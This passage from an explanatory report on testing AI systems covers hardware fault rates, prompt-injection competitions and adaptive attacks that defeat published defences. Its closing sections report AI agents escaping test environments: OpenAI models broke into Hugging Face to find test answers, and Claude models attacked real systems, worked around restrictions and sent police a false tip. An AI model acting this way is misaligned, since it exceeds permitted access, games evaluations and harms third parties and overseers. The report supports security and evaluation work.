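The results include 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours, or about 514 failures per billion hours (FIT), with a 95% interval of roughly 300 to 810 if the incidents were independent. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days, which agrees with Google's estimate of one every week or two while training its first Gemini models. But several incidents came from the same GPUs, so the true uncertainty is larger. The rate also fell as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs.

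To find the cause after an incident, Zheng and colleagues first run two identical copies of the job on the cluster and identify the group of GPUs where the results diverge. This adds about 3% to the running time. Training can then resume without that group within an hour, while engineers look for the defective chip. Checking every calculation in the cluster would take nearly eight times as long as normal training. It could also hide the fault, because the extra checks changed the timing and made two of the defective GPUs fail less often.

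Some researchers try to limit the damage instead. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, repeat the latest training step when an update to the weights looks harmful. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors in one part of the model's attention calculation did the most lasting harm, and protected that part, which increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. Both methods worked in experiments, but the models tested had at most about 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have.

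### Heat, voltage and particle beams

Manufacturers cannot wait years to see how a chip ages, so they run it hotter and at a higher voltage than normal. The usual formula for the effect of heat is

acceleration = e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)],

where the temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10^−5 electronvolts per kelvin) and E measures how strongly heat speeds up a particular kind of damage. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a chip ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C. If 100 chips run for 1,000 hours at 125°C without a failure, they have accumulated the equivalent of 7.8 million hours of normal use. By the zero-failure bound, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/7.8 million per hour, or about 390 FIT.

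A bound of 390 FIT may be good enough for a laptop, but at that rate a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure every 11 days. The result depends heavily on E. If the true value is 0.5, the acceleration is only 22 and the bound rises to about 1,340 FIT. Higher voltage also speeds up wear, but too much heat or voltage can cause damage that would never occur in normal use.

Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron or proton that hits a chip can flip a bit without damaging the chip permanently. A particle beam tests for these errors by delivering years of such hits in a short time. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes how Google exposed a working TPU to a proton beam to find out whether it could operate in orbit. A shielded satellite would receive a radiation dose of about 150 rad a year, according to *The Cost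 and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Google's weakest beam, at 2 rad a minute, delivered that dose in 75 minutes, and its strongest did so in nine seconds.

To convert beam results to field rates, testers calculate the chip's *cross-section*:

cross-section = errors ÷ particles per square centimetre.

Testers then estimate the error rate in use by multiplying the cross-section by the number of particles that hit each square centimetre per hour. In Google's beam, 1 rad corresponds to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre. A chip that makes one error for every 30 rad therefore has a cross-section of 1/(30 × 7.9 million), or about 4.2 × 10^−9 square centimetres. In orbit, at 150 rad a year, it would make five errors a year, which is about 570,000 FIT. At sea level in New York, about 13 high-energy neutrons hit each square centimetre per hour. If they cause errors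 as easily as the protons did, the same chip would have a rate of about 55 FIT.

The conversion is approximate because a beam of one energy only roughly reproduces the mix of particles in space. An intense beam can also flip a second bit before the memory corrects the first, which makes uncorrectable errors more common than in orbit. In Google's test, uncorrectable memory errors stopped the runs, so the researchers could not determine how often the memory would correct an error.

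Beam tests on healthy chips also would not predict faults in defective ones. All the corruption that Lei and colleagues confirmed came from permanent faults in particular GPUs. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which the rate of radiation errors fell almost fourfold as the temperature rose, so testers cannot assume that heat makes every problem worse.

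### Vehicles, robots and satellites

A data centre keeps its chips cool, still and well supplied with power. But a car's computer may start on a freezing morning and later sit in a hot, parked car, while potholes strain its connectors and solder joints. A robot's computer shares a battery with its motors. A chip that overheats or runs short of power usually slows down, which can make a car react late, and this can be as dangerous as reacting wrongly.

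Engineers can add these conditions to a hardware-in-the-loop test by putting the computer in a climate chamber on a vibrating table. They compare its outputs and response times with those of an identical computer on a desk. The test should run until the chip has heated up fully, because a five-minute run may end before the chip slows down.

Silent corruption is harder to find in cars than in data centres, because owners will not bring their cars in every two months for a chip test. If silent corruption occurred at the same rate in car chips as in ByteDance's GPUs, a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have about one incident every two days. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because the chips, workloads and temperatures differ. Many incidents would be harmless. In neutron tests that the 2024 survey describes, most faults did not change what a neural network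 recognised in an image.

Critical systems often run the same calculation on two processors and stop safely if the results differ. A system with three processors can accept the majority's answer and carry on, but it needs three times the computing power. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a design for a satellite's AI chip, lets the operator switch on this kind of duplication only when it matters. In simulations, duplication reduced the share of faults that led to a wrong result from between 6.5% and 7.6% to about 0.2%. Engineers also need to know how often faults happen in orbit to calculate how often wrong results will occur there.

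Broken chips are hard to replace in orbit, so *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, including error-correcting memory, frequent checkpoints and checks on whether the output is plausible. Cooling is also difficult because there is no air to carry heat away. *Space-CIM* (2026) reports that an H100 GPU has trained a small language model in space, but one working GPU is little evidence of how a large number of them would age there.

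### What benchmarks and operators do not report

MLPerf, the best-known benchmark for AI hardware, measures how quickly a system trains a model to a set quality or answers requests. Its runs are too short to measure reliability. If a cluster of 8,192 GPUs has 5 failures per 1,000 server-days, it has a 96% chance of completing a ten-minute run without a failure. A cluster that fails twice as often has a 93% chance, so both would probably get the same score. In a training run lasting months, the second cluster would lose far more time. A fast chip that makes a small arithmetic error could also score well, because training often reaches the required quality anyway.

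Buyers who want to compare reliability will find little public data. Chip makers rarely publish field failure rates for individual models, and Cui and colleagues found limited information on how some parts of NVIDIA's GPUs recover from errors. Cloud providers seldom disclose how many machines they withdraw. Ma and colleagues could study faulty servers only because a provider lent them some before repair.

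The published figures are also hard to compare. Meta reports silent corruption in about one device per thousand but gives no period of use, so this figure cannot be converted to FIT. ByteDance's 13 faulty GPUs correspond to about three per thousand in a year of continuous use. Google's share of corrupted steps cannot be converted either without the number of chips and the length of a step. Since 2023, Meta has worked with Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies on common tests and metrics for such faults. Their partner, the Open Compute Project, is an industry group that shares hardware designs and funds university research on silent corruption. For a useful comparison, operators would have to report the chip's model and age, the hours of use, the definition of a failure and the detection method.

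## Testing cybersecurity with attackers

Unlike hardware faults, which occur regardless of how much harm they do, attackers look for the weakness that serves them best. Testers have to attack a system to find out how well it resists attackers. The result depends on the testers' skill, time and knowledge of the system, so an attack success rate means little without a description of the testers.

### What attackers can target

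An AI system has the weaknesses of ordinary software and some of its own. An attacker who steals an employee's password may not need to fool the airline's refund agent. The National Academies committee warns that traditional threats like this often outweigh the newer ones, and it considers keeping attackers away from the data and the model the first line of defence.

Attackers who can influence the *training data* can poison it by adding examples that teach the model something false or plant a backdoor. The risk returns whenever a developer retrains the model on data from the field. If the airline trained its agent on past chats, every customer would contribute to its training data.

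Other attackers may want to steal the model or find out what it has learned. In a model inversion attack, the attacker sends many queries and uses the replies to reconstruct parts of the training data, such as passengers' details. This can work even with limited access to the model.

Most published tests of language models concern their inputs. In a jailbreak, users try to make a model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model mistakes for instructions it should follow. An indirect injection hides this text in material, such as an email, web page or file, that an agent reads while working for someone else. Image-recognition systems are similarly vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them.

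Injections can do more harm when an AI system is connected to tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injection which makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent run code or send out private data. It cites EchoLeak, a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could exploit it to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

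Attackers can also target *chips*, for example by deliberately flipping bits in memory.

### Why random trials do not measure security

The zero-failure bound works for randomly chosen customer requests but not for attacks. Even after 30,000 failed test attacks, the airline can't put an upper limit on the success rate of real attacks, because the next attacker will not pick from the tester's list.

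In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used language models to attack other language models in 100 simulated tasks. In each task, the attacker had to write text that would be hidden in a tool's reply and make the agent call an unrelated tool with the right details. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on every task when it attacked the newer Gemini 4 Argon, with up to 150 attempts at each. If those 15,000 attempts had been a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate would probably be below one in 5,000. But when Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself with the same limit on attempts, it succeeded on 13 of the 100 tasks, a success rate of at least one in 1,150 attempts.

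Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The true figure can be lower, because some targets resist every attempt while others fail on the first. VentureBeat reports figures that fit this pattern from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. At that rate, eight independent attempts would succeed 79% of the time, yet after 200 attempts attackers had succeeded in only 78.6% of cases.

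The true figure can also be higher, because attackers learn. Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon, which started without any known strategies, attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacker succeeded on 65% of tasks within 150 attempts. When it could save successful strategies and reuse them on later tasks, it succeeded on 95%. An airline that estimated its risk from the first few attacks could therefore greatly underestimate it.

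### Attack success rate and the defenders' response

Testers use *attack success rate* for several different measures:

- The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts.
- The rate per target is the share of targets that attackers break at least once.
- The rate per effort is the share of targets that they break within a fixed budget of queries, hours or money. Some testers give the average cost of a success instead.

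Suppose testers try to get forbidden refunds for 20 types of booking, with 50 attempts at each. In 40 hours they succeed ten times, always with the same two types. The success rate is 1% per attempt and 10% per target (type of booking), and each success took four hours on average. Adding many half-hearted attempts would lower the rate per attempt. The rate per target can't fall as testers make more attempts, so it can't be interpreted without knowing how many they made.

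Two further measures cover the defenders' response. *Time to detect* runs from when an attack succeeds until someone notices it, and *time to recover* runs from detection until the system is working safely again. If an attacker collects $2,000 in forged refunds every hour, detecting the attack after half an hour instead of three hours saves $5,000, even if attackers get in just as often.

Undetected attacks have no detection time, so leaving them out can make a defence look faster than it is. If the airline's staff notice six of ten staged attacks, a median detection time of 30 minutes covers only those six. The median for all ten lies between the two slowest of the six detection times. Testers should report the share of attacks that nobody noticed alongside the median.

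### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, held a month-long public competition sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models. The 44 scenarios used simulated tools. In one, a medical assistant must not disclose another patient's records. An AI system judged each attack first, and government experts reviewed appeals.

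Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The paper reports an average success rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. Participants got every model to produce every type of forbidden behaviour at least once.

Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks in the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the success rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. An agent that refuses a customer's request for someone else's refund may still carry out the same request when it appears in an attached document.

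The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded on nearly all of them for most models. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the success rates apply to an attacker with a good collection of attacks rather than to a beginner.

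Gray Swan organised a second competition only for indirect injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. The table shows the most and least resistant models. Its second and fourth rows are calculated from the published rates.

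| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts per success | about 200 | about 12 |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Attempts that caused the harmful action, hidden or not | about 2% | about 16% |

Attacks on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often per attempt as attacks on Claude, but attackers broke less than three times as many of its scenarios. Without the requirement to hide the attack, the success rate against Claude would have been about four times as high. An airline would probably want to know the rates both with and without this requirement, because a forged refund costs money even if the agent mentions it, but a hidden one takes longer to detect.

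Test results depend on the choice of attacks as well as the choice of measure. When the researchers replayed attacks that had succeeded against one model on others, those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on 44% to 81% of tries, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore overestimate its security. The researchers also found one template that, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so a single attack method may compromise agents from several suppliers.

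Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas when the competition ended. Most models also ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them easier or harder to fool.

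### Adaptive attacks on published defences

An *adaptive* attacker studies a defence and changes the attack until it succeeds. Researchers who invent defences often test them with a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and improve the next proposal, and also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

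Two of the defences rely on instructions. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections, but its training on known attacks gave it little protection against new ones. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks 96%.

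Filters that scan text for attacks did only slightly better. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many harmless messages.

Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injection. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about this check and 95% when they knew how it worked. A tester who keeps the design secret may therefore overestimate the protection, since real attackers could guess the design or learn it from a leak.

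The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power. Attackers targeting filters could also see the confidence score behind each decision, which a company could hide. The researchers also tested each defence separately. Their results show that the original tests were too weak, but not that the defences are useless. A filter that stops careless attackers still leaves fewer attacks for other safeguards to handle.

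In a selection of scenarios, people collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. That comparison dates from 2025, and automated attackers have since improved.

### Developers' own prompt-injection figures

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Results can vary widely even for one model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards. But VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases with safeguards and 78.6% without. These percentages would fit a test with only 14 scenarios, in which attackers succeeded in eight with safeguards and eleven without. If the test was that small, the apparent benefit of the safeguards could easily be due to chance.

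OpenAI's figures also differ between direct and indirect attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time in August 2026. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and between 2.94% and 3.32% of the time against two related models. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red by rewarding it for finding weaknesses, so the test was probably harder than one with a fixed list of attacks.

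Newer models do better on established tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that single attack attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview and about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 on a benchmark built from the 2025 competition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, shows that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every reported injection test. Kurakin and colleagues write that less than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's indirect-injection competitions now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

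Their own attacker had much more success. It consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see one another's best attempts. With up to 320 attempts per task and Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the results were as follows:

| Model under attack | Tasks broken within 150 attempts | Tasks broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
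| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant, but attackers still needed fewer than 900 attempts on average to succeed against it. A program can easily make that many attempts, although a real service might detect them and block the sender.

The researchers switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so the table does not show how often an attack would succeed against Google's products. They also chose harmless goals for the attackers, such as recording a blood pressure reading, to test whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source even when obeying would do no damage. A model might be less likely to follow an instruction to transfer money.

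A smaller experiment used openly malicious goals and left the defences on. A version of the attacker run by GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts each, while an older attack tool broke 2. The success rate was far lower than in the main experiment, which could be due to the defences, the malicious goals, the weaker attacker or the smaller number of attempts.

These figures do not support a ranking of developers, because each company chooses its own scenarios, attackers, number of attempts and safeguards. A model that looks ten times safer may have faced a weaker attacker. A fair comparison would give the same attackers the same budget against every model, as the public competitions partly do.

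### Altered traffic signs on real roads

Attackers can also change what a system's sensors detect. In a well-known demonstration that the National Academies cite, small changes to a stop sign made an image classifier classify it as a speed limit sign. A military opponent could use camouflage or decoys in the same way, without accessing the target's computers.

However, a classifier in a laboratory is only one part of a car. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but they often failed on others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier laboratory results suggested.

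One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign after recognising it, until the car has passed its position. Suppose a car's camera captures 60 images of a stop sign as it approaches, and an alteration hides the sign in 95% of them. A laboratory test that scores each image separately would report a success rate of 95%. But if a single recognition is enough for the car to remember the sign, the attack has to work in all 60 images. If the images were independent, the chance would be

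0.95^60 ≈ 5%.

Consecutive images resemble each other, so the real chance would be higher, but probably well below 95%. The same memory could help an attacker who puts up a false sign, because the car would need to recognise it only once. Testers therefore have to record what the car does on each approach, as well as how its classifier labels each image, at several speeds, distances and light levels.

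### A measured attack on GPU memory

Accidental memory errors usually change bits at random, but an attacker can target one that strongly affects a model's output. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar used a technique called Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one part of a memory chip disturbs the electrical charge in neighbouring cells. On an NVIDIA A6000 GPU, they changed a single bit in the stored weights of an image-recognition model, and its accuracy fell from about 80% to below 1%.

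The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, so the attack is a realistic risk mainly where customers share hardware. Error-correcting memory would have repaired the flipped bit, but on this GPU it reduces the available memory by about 6% and can slow AI work by up to 10%, so some operators leave it off. The model's owner would easily notice accuracy dropping below 1%, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would look for a change that affected only certain inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test could miss.

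### Penetration tests, bug bounties and military exercises

A *penetration test* covers a whole deployment. The airline would hire specialists, agree which systems they may attack, and give them a goal, such as obtaining a forbidden refund or another passenger's address. They could try an injection through an uploaded document, a weak administrator's password, or a payment service that accepts requests from any computer on the network. They usually report a list of weaknesses and the route to the goal. The test reveals combinations of weaknesses that a test of the model alone cannot, because each step may look harmless on its own.

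The testers work for a few weeks within an agreed scope, so they may miss a supplier's system that a real attacker would use. If the live service is too fragile to attack, they can work in a cyber range. Containment also matters when the attackers are AI agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations' systems during security evaluations.

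In a *bug bounty*, a company pays outsiders for each weakness they report. A bounty attracts more people with more varied skills than a penetration test, and it can run for as long as the product is in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bounty, run by Gray Swan and sponsored by several developers, for indirect injections against agents as customers use them. Attacking these agents is more realistic than attacking a model in a simulated task. But a company can't calculate a success rate from a bounty without a record of failed attempts. The number of reports also depends heavily on the prizes, so if reports double after a company doubles its rewards, that doesn't mean the product has become less secure.

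Large companies combine these methods. Google, for example, tests the AI features in its Workspace office software with specialised teams that simulate attackers and with internal and external programmes that look for new kinds of injection.

*Military exercises* add an opponent who can act in the physical world. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires evaluators to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions that include potential enemy action. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is building a specialised AI red team for such tests in its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). The team is meant to attack vehicles that use AI with a combination of physical deception, manipulated inputs, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. For example, an opponent could jam a vehicle's radio link to make it rely on its camera, then place a decoy in front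 of it. The exercises can also show how quickly soldiers notice an attack and whether they can carry on without the AI. Such exercises are expensive, so each combination of attacks gets few trials, and much of what evaluators learn is likely to stay secret.

The methods complement one another:

| Method | Finds best | Often misses | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attacks | Old weaknesses that have returned | Anything new | Rate per attempt |
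| Automated adaptive attacks | Weaknesses that yield to many small changes | Flaws outside the model | Rate within a budget |
| Public competition | Inventive attacks that work on many models | Details of one company's system | Rates per attempt and per target |
| Penetration test | Routes through several components | Systems outside the agreed scope | List of weaknesses, time to detect |
| Bug bounty | Flaws in the live product | Flaws that pay too little to pursue | Confirmed reports |
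| Military exercise | Combined physical and digital attacks | Rare failures | Effect on the mission |

An airline with a limited budget would probably learn most from a penetration test before launch, followed by a bug bounty. It could also run a fixed list of attacks after every update, since this costs little and would show whether a new model had reintroduced an old weakness.

### When a test finds nothing

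A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack can also fail simply because the attacker lacked skill, time or luck. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that tests can never prove a defence robust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

How much a clean result is worth depends on how likely the test was to find a weakness. Suppose the airline thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent has a serious flaw. If the testers would find such a flaw 30% of the time, a clean test lowers the chance only to

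(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

If they would find it 90% of the time, a clean test lowers the chance to about 9%.

The airline can estimate the testers' detection rate by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the system. If they find nine of ten planted flaws and nothing else, the result is fairly reassuring about other flaws of the same kind, but if they find only three, the airline needs better testers. But the airline's own staff invent the planted flaws, so a high score is little evidence that the testers would find attacks nobody there has thought of. The estimate also becomes outdated as attackers improve. Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect record against attacks by Gemini 3.6 Flash until the researchers switched to a stronger attacker.

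## Preventing harm caused by the test itself

The more closely a test resembles real use, the more people and systems it can harm. A serving robot tested in a real restaurant, unlike one in a simulation, can scald someone with soup. Suppose its maker claims that it spills at most once in 10,000 deliveries. Supporting that claim takes 30,000 deliveries without a spill. If the robot actually spills once in 1,000 deliveries, completing the test would cause about 30 spills. Since a single spill means the robot has failed, the maker can stop the test at the first one and avoid the rest. But a stopping rule works only if the testers notice each failure, and some failures harm people who have no part in the test.

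### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act largely does not regulate laboratory tests, but it does regulate tests of high-risk systems "in real world conditions". High-risk systems include some AI for policing and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. The airline's refund agent would probably not be high-risk, so the airline could try it on 1% of its customers without asking for approval under the Act. A hospital's sepsis program would probably be high-risk, as a medical device.

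The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the EU's rules for such tests. The EU published it on 24 July (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and the new testing provisions have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes in marked-up text.

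Articles 57 and 58 cover regulatory sandboxes, which are programmes where a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, following a plan they have both agreed to. (Security testers use the word "sandbox" for an isolated computer environment.) Every member state must set up or join one by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original Act required. The authority can suspend a test if the company can't adequately reduce a serious risk. It cannot fine the company under the Act for mistakes if the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but the company is still liable for damage to third parties. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence that its product complies with the Act.

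Article 59 lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data from other sources, but only for projects that serve a substantial public interest, such as health care or transport safety, and only if anonymous or artificial data would not be enough. They must keep the data isolated and delete it afterwards. A hospital might qualify, but an airline probably could not use this article to test a refund system on old customer messages.

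Outside a sandbox, Articles 60 and 61 set these main conditions:

- The company submits a test plan to the national authority, covering the test's aims, methods, participants, location and duration. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- The company registers the test in an EU database. Only the authorities and the European Commission can read the entry unless the company agrees to make it public.
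- Participants give informed consent beforehand. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Qualified staff oversee the test and can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

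Police forces may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but only if neither the test nor its outcome harms the people involved. That is hard to guarantee in advance, because the purpose of a test is often to find out what effects a system has.

These protections also limit what a test can show. If the hospital has 20,000 admissions in six months and the program makes no dangerous error, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence only that such errors occur in fewer than about one in 6,700 admissions. People who consent may differ from those who refuse. If participants leave after a bad experience and the company deletes their records, it could lose evidence of the failures it most needs to count, though it can reduce this problem by keeping an anonymous tally. Because most registrations are confidential, other hospitals may never learn that a test took place.

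It is also unclear how strictly authorities can enforce Article 60 before the rules that define "high-risk" take effect. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, the same dates as most duties for finished high-risk systems.

### Cars, robots and bystanders

The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to products such as medical devices and lifts. They also added Article 60a, which covers cars, aircraft and machinery, so it probably applies to the restaurant robot if the robot's safety software counts as high-risk. Under Article 60a, each country decides whether to allow real-world tests and must tell the Commission about its rules before applying them. The rules must include consent, oversight and the time limit, but need not require the system's decisions to be reversible. That is realistic because nobody can undo a collision,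 but it makes stopping the machine in time more important.

Consent works poorly for road tests. A passenger can agree to ride in a driverless car, but a company can't ask every pedestrian the car passes, and a pedestrian who objects can withdraw only by avoiding the street. Permits let a public authority decide on everyone's behalf. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public. The state can also restrict a company after granting a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

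An ethics committee reviews studies with human participants before they begin and focuses mainly on those participants. It weighs the risk to them against what the study is likely to teach, so it can reject a study that looks harmless but is too small to answer its question. Article 60 requires a description of the method but does not list a large enough sample among its conditions. It also does not replace existing duties to obtain ethics review, so a hospital may need approval both under Article 60 and from an ethics committee. Companies often release new software to a small share of users without any such review, even though those users are in effect taking part in an experiment.

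### Security tests that reached outside systems

None of these rules would have prevented the accidents of 2026, because the companies involved thought their tests were sealed off from the public. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software, with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

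Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible for the break-in. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

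OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They blocked one route and repaired the affected system, and the security tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access.

The design of the test contributed too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents already had the answer that OpenAI's scoring program checked for. They kept going because they had read about a stricter scoring rule, but OpenAI did not use that rule, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Testers could reduce this risk by removing tasks that may be impossible, or by giving agents an acceptable way to report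 that they found no solution.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to real systems. The runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. A later search of 481 million transcripts raised the number of incidents from three to four, all in tests by Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

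The table summarises the two companies' disclosures from July and August:

| Developer | Outside systems affected | Time to detect | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | 54 days after the first unintended internet access, and about 8 days after the break-in | The main model is out of use, and test environments have stricter isolation and monitoring |
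| Anthropic, with Irregular | Three organisations: several hundred database records at one, stolen credentials at another and a compromised application at the third | Up to about three months | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests when it found signs of the problem, and planned closer monitoring of transcripts and suppliers |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within about five days, faster than OpenAI, and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. The break-in had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI (2026) accepted that its tighter controls would slow its research.

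The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic found them only by reviewing old transcripts, so a developer that keeps no transcripts could easily miss similar ones. Anthropic's own checks could have caught them sooner, and it says that testing the internet connections beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have helped.

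The Claude models did real damage partly because they thought they were in a test, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises one. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but three uncontrolled cases are too few to show that newer models are safer.

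In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the model act as intended). It later called the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. A false belief that the target was not real therefore does not fully explain its behaviour, and correcting the instructions would not have been a sufficient safeguard.

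Developers have also disclosed less damaging actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers one of these cases, from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal.

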